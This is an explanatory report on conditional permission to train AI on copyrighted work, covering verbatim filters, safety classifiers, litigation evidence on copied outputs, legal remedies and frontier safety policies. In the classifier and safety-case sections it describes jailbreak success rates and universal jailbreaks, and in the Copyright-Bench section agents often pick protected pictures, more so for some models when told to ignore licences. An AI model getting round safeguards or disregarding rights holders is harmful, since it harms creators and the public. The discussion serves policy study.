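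In a brief in the lawsuit over authors' books, OpenAI (2026) says it is infeasible to check every output against the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so its filter uses a compact index called a Bloom filter. The index is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the software runs it through several formulas that each pick a position in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it calculates the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is not in the index. If they are all 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set the same bits by chance.

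With ten bits per stored sequence and seven formulas, about 0.8 percent of lookups produce an accidental match. A developer can reduce such errors by waiting for several matches in a row, since the chance of five accidental matches in a row is roughly one in 30 billion.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy of a sequence it holds. The developer can therefore make one guarantee: while the filter is running properly, nobody using its service will receive an exact run of indexed text longer than a chosen limit. Offering this guarantee to the newspaper would take little storage. An archive of 500,000 articles of 600 words each contains about 300 million sequences, and an index of them would fit in less than 400 megabytes.

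OpenAI's own index includes only the sequences that the company found, through testing, its models were most likely to reproduce. The filter therefore doesn't protect an article that the tests missed.

### What exact matching misses, and what it wrongly stops

Ippolito and co-authors described the main weakness of filters in 2022, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training data, but the model still produced memorised passages with small changes. A 2024 test called CopyBench checked whether models reuse a novel's events and characters as well as its sentences. In that test, methods applied while the model writes mostly reduced literal copying and did little to reduce the reuse of events and characters.

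A Spanish translation of the newspaper's article shares almost no word sequences with the English original, so the filter would let it through, even though translation is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The filter would also let through a close paraphrase or a drawing of a famous character, both of which can infringe copyright. It would let through imitations of a columnist's style too, but copyright law allows those.

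Filters that check outputs against an index of training text can also miss retrieved text, because the index won't contain an article published this morning. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also distinguishes retrieval from training in a brief that supports neither side in the New York litigation. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation thinks that OpenAI's training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not.

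Exact matching also blocks text that people are entitled to receive. A student who asks for the Gettysburg Address should get it word for word. OpenAI points out that the first stage of training doesn't teach a model to distinguish a public-domain speech from a popular copyrighted passage, because both appear repeatedly in the data. An index built from text the model tends to reproduce also mixes the two until someone removes the public-domain text.

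The newspaper's archive would need similar cleaning because it contains speeches, court judgments and agency stories that the newspaper doesn't own, and some of its articles may be out of copyright. *The New York Times*, for example, is suing OpenAI over articles that go back to 1928, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. American copyright in works published that year ran out at the end of 2023, so somebody would have to remove newly expired articles from the index every January. Matching text against a clean index still wouldn't distinguish a reviewer's lawful quotation from an unlawful copy, or show that a journalist had pasted in her own article to have it proofread.

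Few published figures show how often verbatim filters wrongly block outputs. GitHub says that typically less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, but some of those matches will be standard routines that nobody owns. OpenAI's description of its filter doesn't include a rate.

### Classifiers for harms that have no original

Matching can't enforce a rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent, because a dangerous answer may be entirely new text. Developers instead use a classifier, a second model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless, to score the user's request, the answer or both. The software blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. Because the classifier learns from meaning as well as wording, it can often recognise a paraphrase or a translation. Developers use classifiers against harms such as weapons instructions, malicious code and the sexual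 abuse of children.

In early 2025 Anthropic published results for classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to defeat Claude's safeguards, 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 24 percent. In January 2026 the company described a version that needed less computation, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. That version refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Most of those refusals were presumably mistakes, because very few ordinary users ask about weapons.

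Determined users sometimes get past both verbatim filters and classifiers.

A classifier would not reliably detect whether an answer copies the newspaper's article unless it also had the article to compare. It could recognize text that reads like a news report, but most news reports a chatbot writes don't copy anyone. So a developer that has promised not to copy and not to help with weapons needs one filter that compares answers with the articles and a classifier that detects weapons help, and has to report error rates for each.

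### Twenty-four conversations in 20 million

The litigation against OpenAI has produced unusually detailed evidence of how often copied text reaches real users. The court ordered the company to give the news publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company gave this figure in September 2026 and repeated it in a filing of 23 October.

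OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the September brief, adds that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.02 and 1.1 per million. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words long, so none would have broken a licence that allowed up to fifty consecutive words. In the same conversations, OpenAI's expert found 14 passages from the books in the authors' lawsuit, one of them 122 words long.

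Copied text appeared in 24 of the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. Those conversations contained about 95 million outputs, so the rate per output is only about one in four million. But OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, about 1,200 of those conversations would contain copied text.

Suppose OpenAI added a further filter that caught 99 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of all other conversations. In a billion conversations, it would miss 12 copies and raise about a million false alarms, so about one alarm in 840 would be correct. Automatically blocking every flagged answer would withhold about a million harmless ones. Having people review the alarms at one a minute would take nearly 17,000 hours. A filter for long exact copies can have a false alarm rate much lower than 0.1 percent, because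 accidental matches are so rare, but a filter that also tried to catch close paraphrases probably couldn't.

Finding no copies in 20 million random conversations wouldn't have proved that copying never happens either. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)<sup>20,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 150 per billion. Rates up to that level therefore couldn't have been ruled out at 95 percent confidence. With 24 cases, the plausible range is about 770 to 1,790 per billion. To support a promise of no more than one per billion, the developer would have to search about three billion random conversations and find no copies.

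OpenAI's expert also asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. By the same calculation, this rules out only copying rates above roughly 44 per million, which is far higher than the rate in real conversations.

Deliberate tests produced more copying. OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles at issue. It says they got, on average, less than 4.4 percent of each of those articles. *The Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6 percent of them would be about 157,000. In the authors' case, an expert who tried more than 5.3 million prompts got 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones*.

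The sampled conversations are the better evidence if the newspaper's licence limits copying in ordinary use, but the deliberate tests matter more if it covers everything a persistent user could get from the model.

### The publishers' answer

The publishers have mainly challenged the sample. In July 2026, *The Times* and four other news groups asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after *The Times* sued, and kept deleting them after a judge ordered it to stop. They also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample, leaving conversations that used retrieval under-represented.

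Replacing a tenth of the sample would not by itself make 24 far too low. The true rate would be roughly double the measured one only if the lost conversations were about ten times as likely as the others to contain copies. The complaint about retrieval may be more serious, because a chatbot that has just fetched an article has the full text available to copy.

OpenAI rejects the allegations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence. The motion was still pending in September, when the publishers asked for judgment on all their claims except those over OpenAI's outputs. According to PPC Land, they held those back because they thought a decision on the sample had to come first.

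The number of hits seems to depend heavily on how a hit is defined. OpenAI (2025) had earlier written that the publishers conceded that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations might support their case. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, at least eight times as many as the 24. Both figures can be correct, because a conversation can be relevant without containing a verbatim copy.

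The publishers also argue that the training was unlawful for reasons that have little to do with verbatim copying. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their October brief, which argues that the chatbot serves the same purpose as the articles and that the companies copied whole articles and must disprove harm to the market. If Judge Stein accepts those arguments, OpenAI's defence will fail even if its chatbot very rarely reproduces articles verbatim.

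More evidence may come from conversation logs that predate OpenAI's filter against copying. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million of these logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing them with later logs could show roughly how much copying the filter prevents, although OpenAI's models changed over the same period.

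### What monitoring can and cannot show

If permission depends on continued compliance, monitoring is essential, because without records nobody can tell whether the developer is still complying. Monitoring can help estimate how often the model outputs copies and reveal particular failures that the developer can then fix. But it detects a copy only after a user has received it, and only if somebody kept the conversation.

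Many conversations leave no usable record. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed almost all the logs from its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models, and that OpenAI denies having control over business customers' ChatGPT logs. Some of this may be ordinary privacy practice rather than misconduct, but either way the sample covers only consumer ChatGPT, so it can't be used to measure how often other companies' products built on the same models copy articles.

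Privacy limits access to the records that do exist. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million and then fought an order to hand those over, arguing that nearly all were irrelevant to the case. Judge Stein upheld the order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order restricting use of the evidence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company also set access controls to stop *The Times* copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

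Removing identifying details can destroy the evidence an auditor is looking for. News articles contain many names, and each one that software masks interrupts a run of matching words. OpenAI first produced the logs with more than 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called them "unusable". The next version still hid some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which the publishers say hampered their searches.

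The process was also slow. The publishers asked for output logs in mid-2024 and got a searchable version in late January 2026, a week before evidence gathering ended. The newest models in the case are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI has released others since. At that pace, the newspaper might not learn about the article from the ninth month until after the developer had retired the model that produced it.

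Outside experts also depended on OpenAI for their working conditions. They had to search the training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers say the company interrupted their searches and erased some of their programs and results. OpenAI says a change *The Times* had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and no data was lost.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI could have spared everyone much of this work, because by June 2023 it already had 78 million conversations with identifying details removed and tools for searching them. If so, a less intrusive audit was possible. The newspaper could supply its articles, the developer could search all its logs, and only the matching passages would leave the company. The newspaper would have to trust the search, but an independent auditor could test it by planting known copies in the logs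 and checking that the search found them. The publishers and OpenAI had no agreement covering such an audit, but a licence could set its terms before training begins, including how long the developer keeps logs and what counts as a match.

### Agents that copy by acting

An agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can copy a work without generating any of it. Suppose a customer asks a developer's agent to lay out a newsletter, and the agent takes a photograph from a newspaper's website. The model may output only a file name, which a text filter is unlikely to block. The photograph also may never have been in the training data.

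In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested how agents choose pictures. They gave 11 models a folder of 200 photographs, half in the public domain and half from a commercial picture library. They paired the photographs so that both halves looked equally good. Each agent had to choose a picture for a web page, a product such as a T-shirt, or a pitch to investors. It could open a file's details and read a copyright notice. The researchers varied the instructions and ran each combination 240 times. They also gave the tasks to 176 people without legal training.

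The table shows how often people and four of the models chose a protected picture for the web page.

| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | In a hurry and told not to worry about licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 64.6% |

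Half the pictures were protected, so an agent that ignored copyright would choose a protected one about half the time. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and the best model did only somewhat better. Telling the models to respect copyright helped all of them, but none did as well as people given the same instruction.

When the user dismissed licensing, all seven closed models chose fewer protected pictures than when nobody mentioned it, while all four open-weight models chose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that the closed models may have become more careful simply because the user brought up licences.

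The researchers read 100 of the failures. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the file's details. In another 25 percent, it read the notice but lost track of it, or assumed that the user had already cleared any picture in the project folder. An employee might reasonably assume the same. The test treats every protected picture as unlicensed, so it may overstate how often agents would infringe at a company that pays for its pictures. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

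The developer could put a check outside the model. In the main version of this test, every file carried an accurate notice, so a short program that rejected every file without a public-domain notice would have made no mistakes. But real files often have no notice. When the researchers removed the notices, many of the models chose protected pictures more often, and the program would have had to reject every file.

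A licence written for chatbots could easily fail to cover this kind of copying. If the newspaper wants its condition to cover agents, it should specify in the licence that the limit applies to files an agent downloads, moves or publishes as well as to the words the model writes. The developer would also have to keep records of the agent's actions, because a log of its messages might not show what it copied.

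### Open-weight models

The developer can enforce filters and monitoring only when conversations pass through computers it controls. Once someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere, that person decides whether to use a filter or keep logs. The developer doesn't receive the prompts or answers, so it can't count copied articles and usually doesn't learn of a problem until someone complains. It also can't update an index on that person's machine.

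After releasing a model, its developer can still offer tools for filtering outputs. Meta publishes a classifier called Llama Guard that people can run alongside its models, but they can leave it out. A developer could require a filter in the model's licence, which might work with a large company that hosts the model for the public and has a reputation to protect. The requirement would be almost impossible to enforce against someone running the model on a private computer. Safeguards trained into the weights need no separate software, but fine-tuning can remove them.

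The developer of an open-weight model can therefore vouch for its test results as of the day of release, and promise the newspaper that it will filter and monitor any service it runs itself. It can't honestly promise a particular rate of copying across every instance of the model in use.

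## Who bears the loss when a trained model breaks the condition?

A developer that trains a chatbot on the newspaper's archive cannot promise that the chatbot will never reproduce an article. If it reproduces one, the developer might have to fix the problem, pay, take the model out of service or delete it. The law allows each of these outcomes in some circumstances, and their costs differ enormously.

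### Repair within a set time

A duty to repair usually comes from a contract, such as a licence that ends only if the developer fails to stop the copying by a deadline. CC BY-SA 4.0 treats breaches roughly this way.

The nearest real case is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which Anthropic agreed to maintain its guardrails against copying song lyrics. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that the parties resolved their dispute over outputs outside court.

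The licence also has to define what counts as a repair. Adding the article to a filter's index is quick and cheap, but removing it from the model's weights may require retraining. A newspaper that cares only about what readers receive should accept the filter.

### Damages or a royalty

In the United States, a copyright owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits. If it registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calculates the possible statutory damages for the 482,460 books in that case. Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the minimum of $750 a book and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. That range helps explain why the company settled after the court ruled in its favor on training.

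Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and all copies made from those files. It had 30 days from final judgment to do so, unless another legal duty required it to preserve the files. It could keep the copies it had scanned from printed books.

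The destruction clause mentions datasets but not models. A court that agreed with the Munich judges that weights can contain copies might ask whether a model trained on the pirated files was itself a copy that had to be destroyed. Anthropic avoided that question for its commercial products by stating in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on the two collections. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) nevertheless describes the payments as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude.

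The settlement leaves all claims over outputs open and covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025. An author who collects $3,000 can still sue if Claude reproduces her book. National Law Review reports that the court considered this narrow release a benefit to the authors. The $1.5 billion therefore covers how Anthropic acquired and kept books, and it is of little use in estimating what a copied output would cost.

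A court can also let a wrongdoer continue but make it pay to do so, as with a royalty. In *The Deletion Remedy*, law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) compares this to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and removing the intrusion would be very expensive, courts usually leave the building standing, and the builder may have to buy the strip of land.

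### An order to stop serving the model

A judge who finds infringement can issue an injunction ordering it to stop. The owner must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury that money would not adequately compensate, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Farella Braun + Martel concludes from Judge Lee's refusal to stop Anthropic's training in *Concord* that injunctions against AI training are still far from viable, though not because they are technically infeasible.

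A case about facial recognition comes closer to an order based on outputs. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used software to identify suspected shoplifters. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, the software produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching a customer with someone whose picture came from a store thousands of miles away. Employees followed and searched innocent people, and sometimes called the police. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it or regularly monitor it afterwards.

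The Federal Trade Commission relied on its power to act against unfair business practices in its case against Rite Aid. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, the company may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must also stop using any similar biometric system whose risks to consumers it can't control, a requirement close to a continuing condition.

An order to take a model out of service costs the developer revenue every day, but the developer keeps the model. It can repair the model and ask to put it back into service.

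### Deletion

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in a case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The law firm Mintz (2024) explains that the order covered any algorithm that came "in whole or in part" from data the company had illegally collected from Facebook users.

Everalbum ran an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that the company switched on facial recognition for most users without asking, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite having promised to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed from users' photos. It had ninety days to delete the models, according to Mintz.

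WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app collected children's personal information without their parents' permission. In 2022 WW agreed to delete the information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the agency never alleged that Kurbo had trained an algorithm on the data, so there may have been no algorithm to destroy.

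In both cases the agency objected to how the company had obtained or kept data, and harmless outputs would not have been a defence. Rite Aid also had to delete the algorithms developed from its images, but the case against it was largely about false matches. None of the companies challenged its order in court. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on when deleting a model is appropriate.

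The agency now seems less keen on deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, saying that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He spoke on the day the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The settlement didn't require any deletion, but Clarifai deleted the photographs and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), although the agency had not accused it of wrongdoing.

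Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *deletion is not infringement*, 2025). The statute's examples of such articles include moulds, master tapes and film negatives. Wilf-Townsend thinks a model that can generate copies of its training data plausibly qualifies. If so, a court might be able to order a model's deletion because its outputs infringed, even if its training was fair use. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its work.

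A judge may refuse such a request, and Wilf-Townsend argues that judges should first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. By his estimate, Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of GPT-4's reported training data. Under a rule that requires destroying any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data, a model like GPT-4 could be destroyed over one 500-word blog post.

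Supporters of deletion reply that companies take data to build models. If a company deletes the data, pays a modest fine and keeps the model, it still has most of what it wanted. Wilf-Townsend accepts this where unlawful data account for most of a model's value. Otherwise, he would have judges consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model will go on causing, who else depends on it, and whether a milder order would work.

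On that approach, the newspaper would rarely get a deletion order over one article, because the developer can block the article with a filter. Its case for deletion would look stronger if the developer had released the weights, since a filter wouldn't help. But an order against the developer generally doesn't bind people who have already downloaded the model, so deleting the developer's copy would do little good.

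### Four causes of a breach

Under strict liability, the developer is responsible for a breach however careful it was, while under a duty of reasonable care it is responsible only if it failed to take precautions that a reasonable developer would have taken. American copyright law already holds whoever makes an infringing copy strictly liable. An innocent mistake may reduce the damages but is not a defence. It is less clear whether a court would treat the user or the provider as the maker of a copy that a chatbot produces.

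| Cause of the breach | Strict liability | Duty of reasonable care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor safeguards | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| A rare failure despite good safeguards | The developer pays | The newspaper bears the loss |
| A user who sought the output | The developer pays, and may try to recover the money from the user | The user pays, if the developer had guarded against foreseeable attempts |
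| A third party who altered the model | The developer pays, if the condition covers altered versions | The third party pays if it was careless, and the developer pays if it ignored a known risk |

A developer that never removed duplicates or tested for memorisation should pay under either rule.

Losses from rare failures are harder to assign. A duty of care would make the developer pay only if it was careless, which sounds fairer to the developer. Szpunar's test for chatbot providers in Europe has a similar effect, since it usually spares a provider that took suitable measures. But under a duty of care, the newspaper would have to prove what the developer did wrong, using logs and test results that the developer holds. The publishers suing OpenAI waited about a year and a half for searchable logs. The developer can also spread the cost of rare failures across all its customers, whereas the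 newspaper can't. These are good reasons to make the developer pay for the loss even if it was careful, though Cohen's proposed indemnity would instead depend on how often the work appeared in the training data. They are weak grounds for ending a careful developer's permission to train, because it could have done little more to prevent the failure.

A user who sends thousands of prompts to extract an article and then publishes it should bear most of the loss. Simply asking for the article is normal use, which the developer should expect. Strict liability also gives the newspaper a reason to hire people to attack the chatbot until it produces a breach. A licence can address this by treating the newspaper's own tests as evidence of a fault to repair, but not as grounds for payment.

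Third parties may be innocent too. A publisher might fine-tune a model on its own novels and find that it produces another author's sentences. The publisher is not at fault in the way that a company stripping out a filter to sell pirated articles clearly is. There is now published evidence that this can happen, so a developer that sells fine-tuning should test for it and bear the loss if it didn't. An open-weight developer can't supervise later changes, but it can run the same tests before release and keep the weights private if the results are bad.

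### How each rule changes what a developer spends

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the developer expects to earn $102 million from it. With basic safeguards, there is a 10 percent chance that the model will break the condition soon after launch. A breach would cost the newspaper $5 million, and the developer could repair the model for $1 million. If the developer had to delete the model instead, it would spend another $100 million on a replacement. For simplicity, assume the replacement never breaks the condition.

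The developer can also buy better safeguards. The last three columns of the table show the price of the safeguards plus the developer's expected loss from a breach (the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost to the developer).

| Safeguards | Price | Chance of breach | Repair only | Repair and full damages | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Nothing extra | 10% | $0.10 million | $0.60 million | $10 million |
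| Better | $0.2 million | 4% | $0.24 million | $0.44 million | $4.2 million |
| Strictest | $2 million | 1% | $2.01 million | $2.06 million | $3 million |

If the developer only has to repair the model, it will keep the basic safeguards, because improving them costs more than it saves. The newspaper then faces a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million.

If the developer must compensate the newspaper even when the developer was careful, it pays for all the harm. It will therefore buy the better safeguards, which are the cheapest choice for the developer and the newspaper combined.

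The threat of deletion pushes the developer to choose the strictest safeguards, which cost $1.8 million more than the better ones but prevent only about $180,000 more in expected harm and repairs.

A duty of reasonable care leads a developer to choose the same safeguards as full damages would, provided the court sets the right standard. If the court requires the better safeguards, a developer that buys them pays for repairs but not for damages. Its expected cost is $240,000, compared with $600,000 if it keeps the basic ones. The newspaper bears the remaining expected loss of $200,000. If the court wrongly accepted the basic safeguards as reasonable, the developer would not buy the better ones.

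The rules also affect whether the developer trains the model. Before the costs of safeguards and breaches, the developer expects to make $2 million. It would expect to make $1.9 million if it only had to repair breaches, $1.76 million under a duty of reasonable care and $1.56 million with full damages. Under a deletion rule it would expect to lose $1 million, so it wouldn't train the model, even though the model would have been worth more than the harm it caused.

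This depends on the invented numbers. A developer expecting a profit of $50 million would train under any of these rules. If the condition prohibited giving instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, a breach could do far more than $100 million of harm, and the strictest safeguards would be worth buying. Timing also matters, since deleting a model that was about to be retired costs the developer very little.

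Courts might order deletion more often than developers carry it out. In the example, the newspaper could agree not to enforce the order in return for payment, and the developer would pay tens of millions of dollars to keep its model. Wilf-Townsend thinks this is reasonable when most of the model's value comes from the wrongdoing. He warns that otherwise, anyone with a small claim can use the threat of deletion to demand a payment unrelated to the harm.

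### Are output conditions good policy?

An output condition gives the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. If the newspaper charged a flat fee and set no limit on outputs, the developer would have no reason under the licence to spend money on removing duplicates or testing for memorisation. The condition also preserves harmless uses, since the model can still learn from forty years of local reporting and answer questions about it. The newspaper gives up much less this way than it would if the chatbot could recite its articles. A ban on training would protect the articles but would also prevent the model from giving those answers.

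Developers object that they may learn whether they have complied only after spending $100 million. A well-drafted licence can address much of this objection by setting the compliance test, the time allowed for repairs and a cap on damages before training starts. The objection is stronger against fair use and other retrospective tests, because nobody negotiates their terms in advance.

Output conditions could also lead to excessive blocking. A developer that must pay whenever its model copies an article, but not when it refuses a lawful quotation, will tend to block both. Limiting the condition to long verbatim passages would help, since filters for those raise few false alarms. But students and reviewers who want lawful quotations don't take part in the negotiation, and the newspaper has no reason to insist that the chatbot answer them. A legislature or regulator would have to protect them,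 perhaps by requiring developers to report how often their filters block lawful text.

Large companies with closed models would find these conditions easiest to meet, because they control the filters and logs and can survive an occasional award of damages. A start-up that broke the conditions might lose its only model. Other arrangements favour rich companies too, since few start-ups could pay large licence fees or a $1.5 billion settlement. When somebody alters an open-weight model after release, either its developer or the newspaper must bear the loss. Judging the model by its tests on the day of release would reduce the developer's disadvantage by shifting that loss to the newspaper.

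Some authors object to the training itself. A novelist may not want her books used to build a product that competes with her, even if it never repeats a sentence from them. A condition on outputs can't meet this objection. Such a condition works best in a licence, because she can refuse to grant one or set a price. If a legislature instead allowed training for any model whose outputs contained no copied text, she could not refuse.

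## How does this compare with conditional permission in AI safety policy?

A novelist can refuse to license her books, but nobody asks permission from the people a cyberattack or an engineered virus would harm. In AI safety policy, companies and governments set conditions on their behalf. These conditions mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and depend on what a model can do and how well its developer can keep it from doing harm.

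### Safeguards that rise with capability

Several leading developers have published frameworks that tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its Transparency Hub. Until early 2026, the policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft of model weights for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised that if those protections weren't ready, it would stop scaling up or deploying its models until they were.

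Anthropic's policy was close to a prior condition, because the company had to have the safeguards before it could go further. But Anthropic wrote the condition, judged whether it had met it and could change it. A company has to follow its own framework only if a law or contract requires it to. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, though the policy still exists in a weaker form. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* attributes the change to competition, since a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on.

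### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is also voluntary, commits the company to review a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal deployments.

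Anthropic's defence of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, shows how such an argument fits together, although the company didn't call it a safety case. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* contains roughly this argument:

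1. The safeguards block most requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them.
2. The jailbreaks that remain are either narrow or very expensive to find. No tester had found a universal one.
3. Monitoring catches the attacks that succeed. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study them.
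4. Fable 5 is therefore about as risky as models already on the market.

An outside reviewer can challenge each step separately. The second step, for example, depends on how hard the testers tried, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

### Approval before release

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in accepting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. The proposal has not become law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Government agencies or testers they license would have to test frontier models. The government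 could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, but would have to follow a defined procedure.

Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks he wanted tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

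An older Senate bill takes a narrower approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill makes release conditional on taking part, so a developer could comply even if its model tested badly. Congress has not passed the bill.

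Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government power to block models but expects disputes about when to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. The newspaper and its developer can also disagree about substantial similarity, but they can at least compare the disputed answer with the article.

### Limits on training itself

Some proposals avoid that judgment by limiting the resources that go into a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways to slow development that Amodei considers. A government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of more capable models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for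 building better safeguards.

Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe, much as the NIH can check who holds a model's weights without testing what the model has memorised. Like the NIH's rule, a cap has the drawback of treating careful and careless developers alike.

A waiting period is another simple limit. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The company wouldn't have to prove anything about the model's outputs, but it and outside evaluators would have more time to find problems.

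The strictest proposals are international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would verify this by tracking AI chips and their use. No government has signed it. Lifland cites it as one model for a deal and thinks some agreement with China is probably necessary, because making advanced AI safe may take many years and the American lead is much shorter.

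### The law as it stands

Europe comes closest to a legal condition on training. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Signatories define levels of risk in advance and commit to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They explain that judgment in a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

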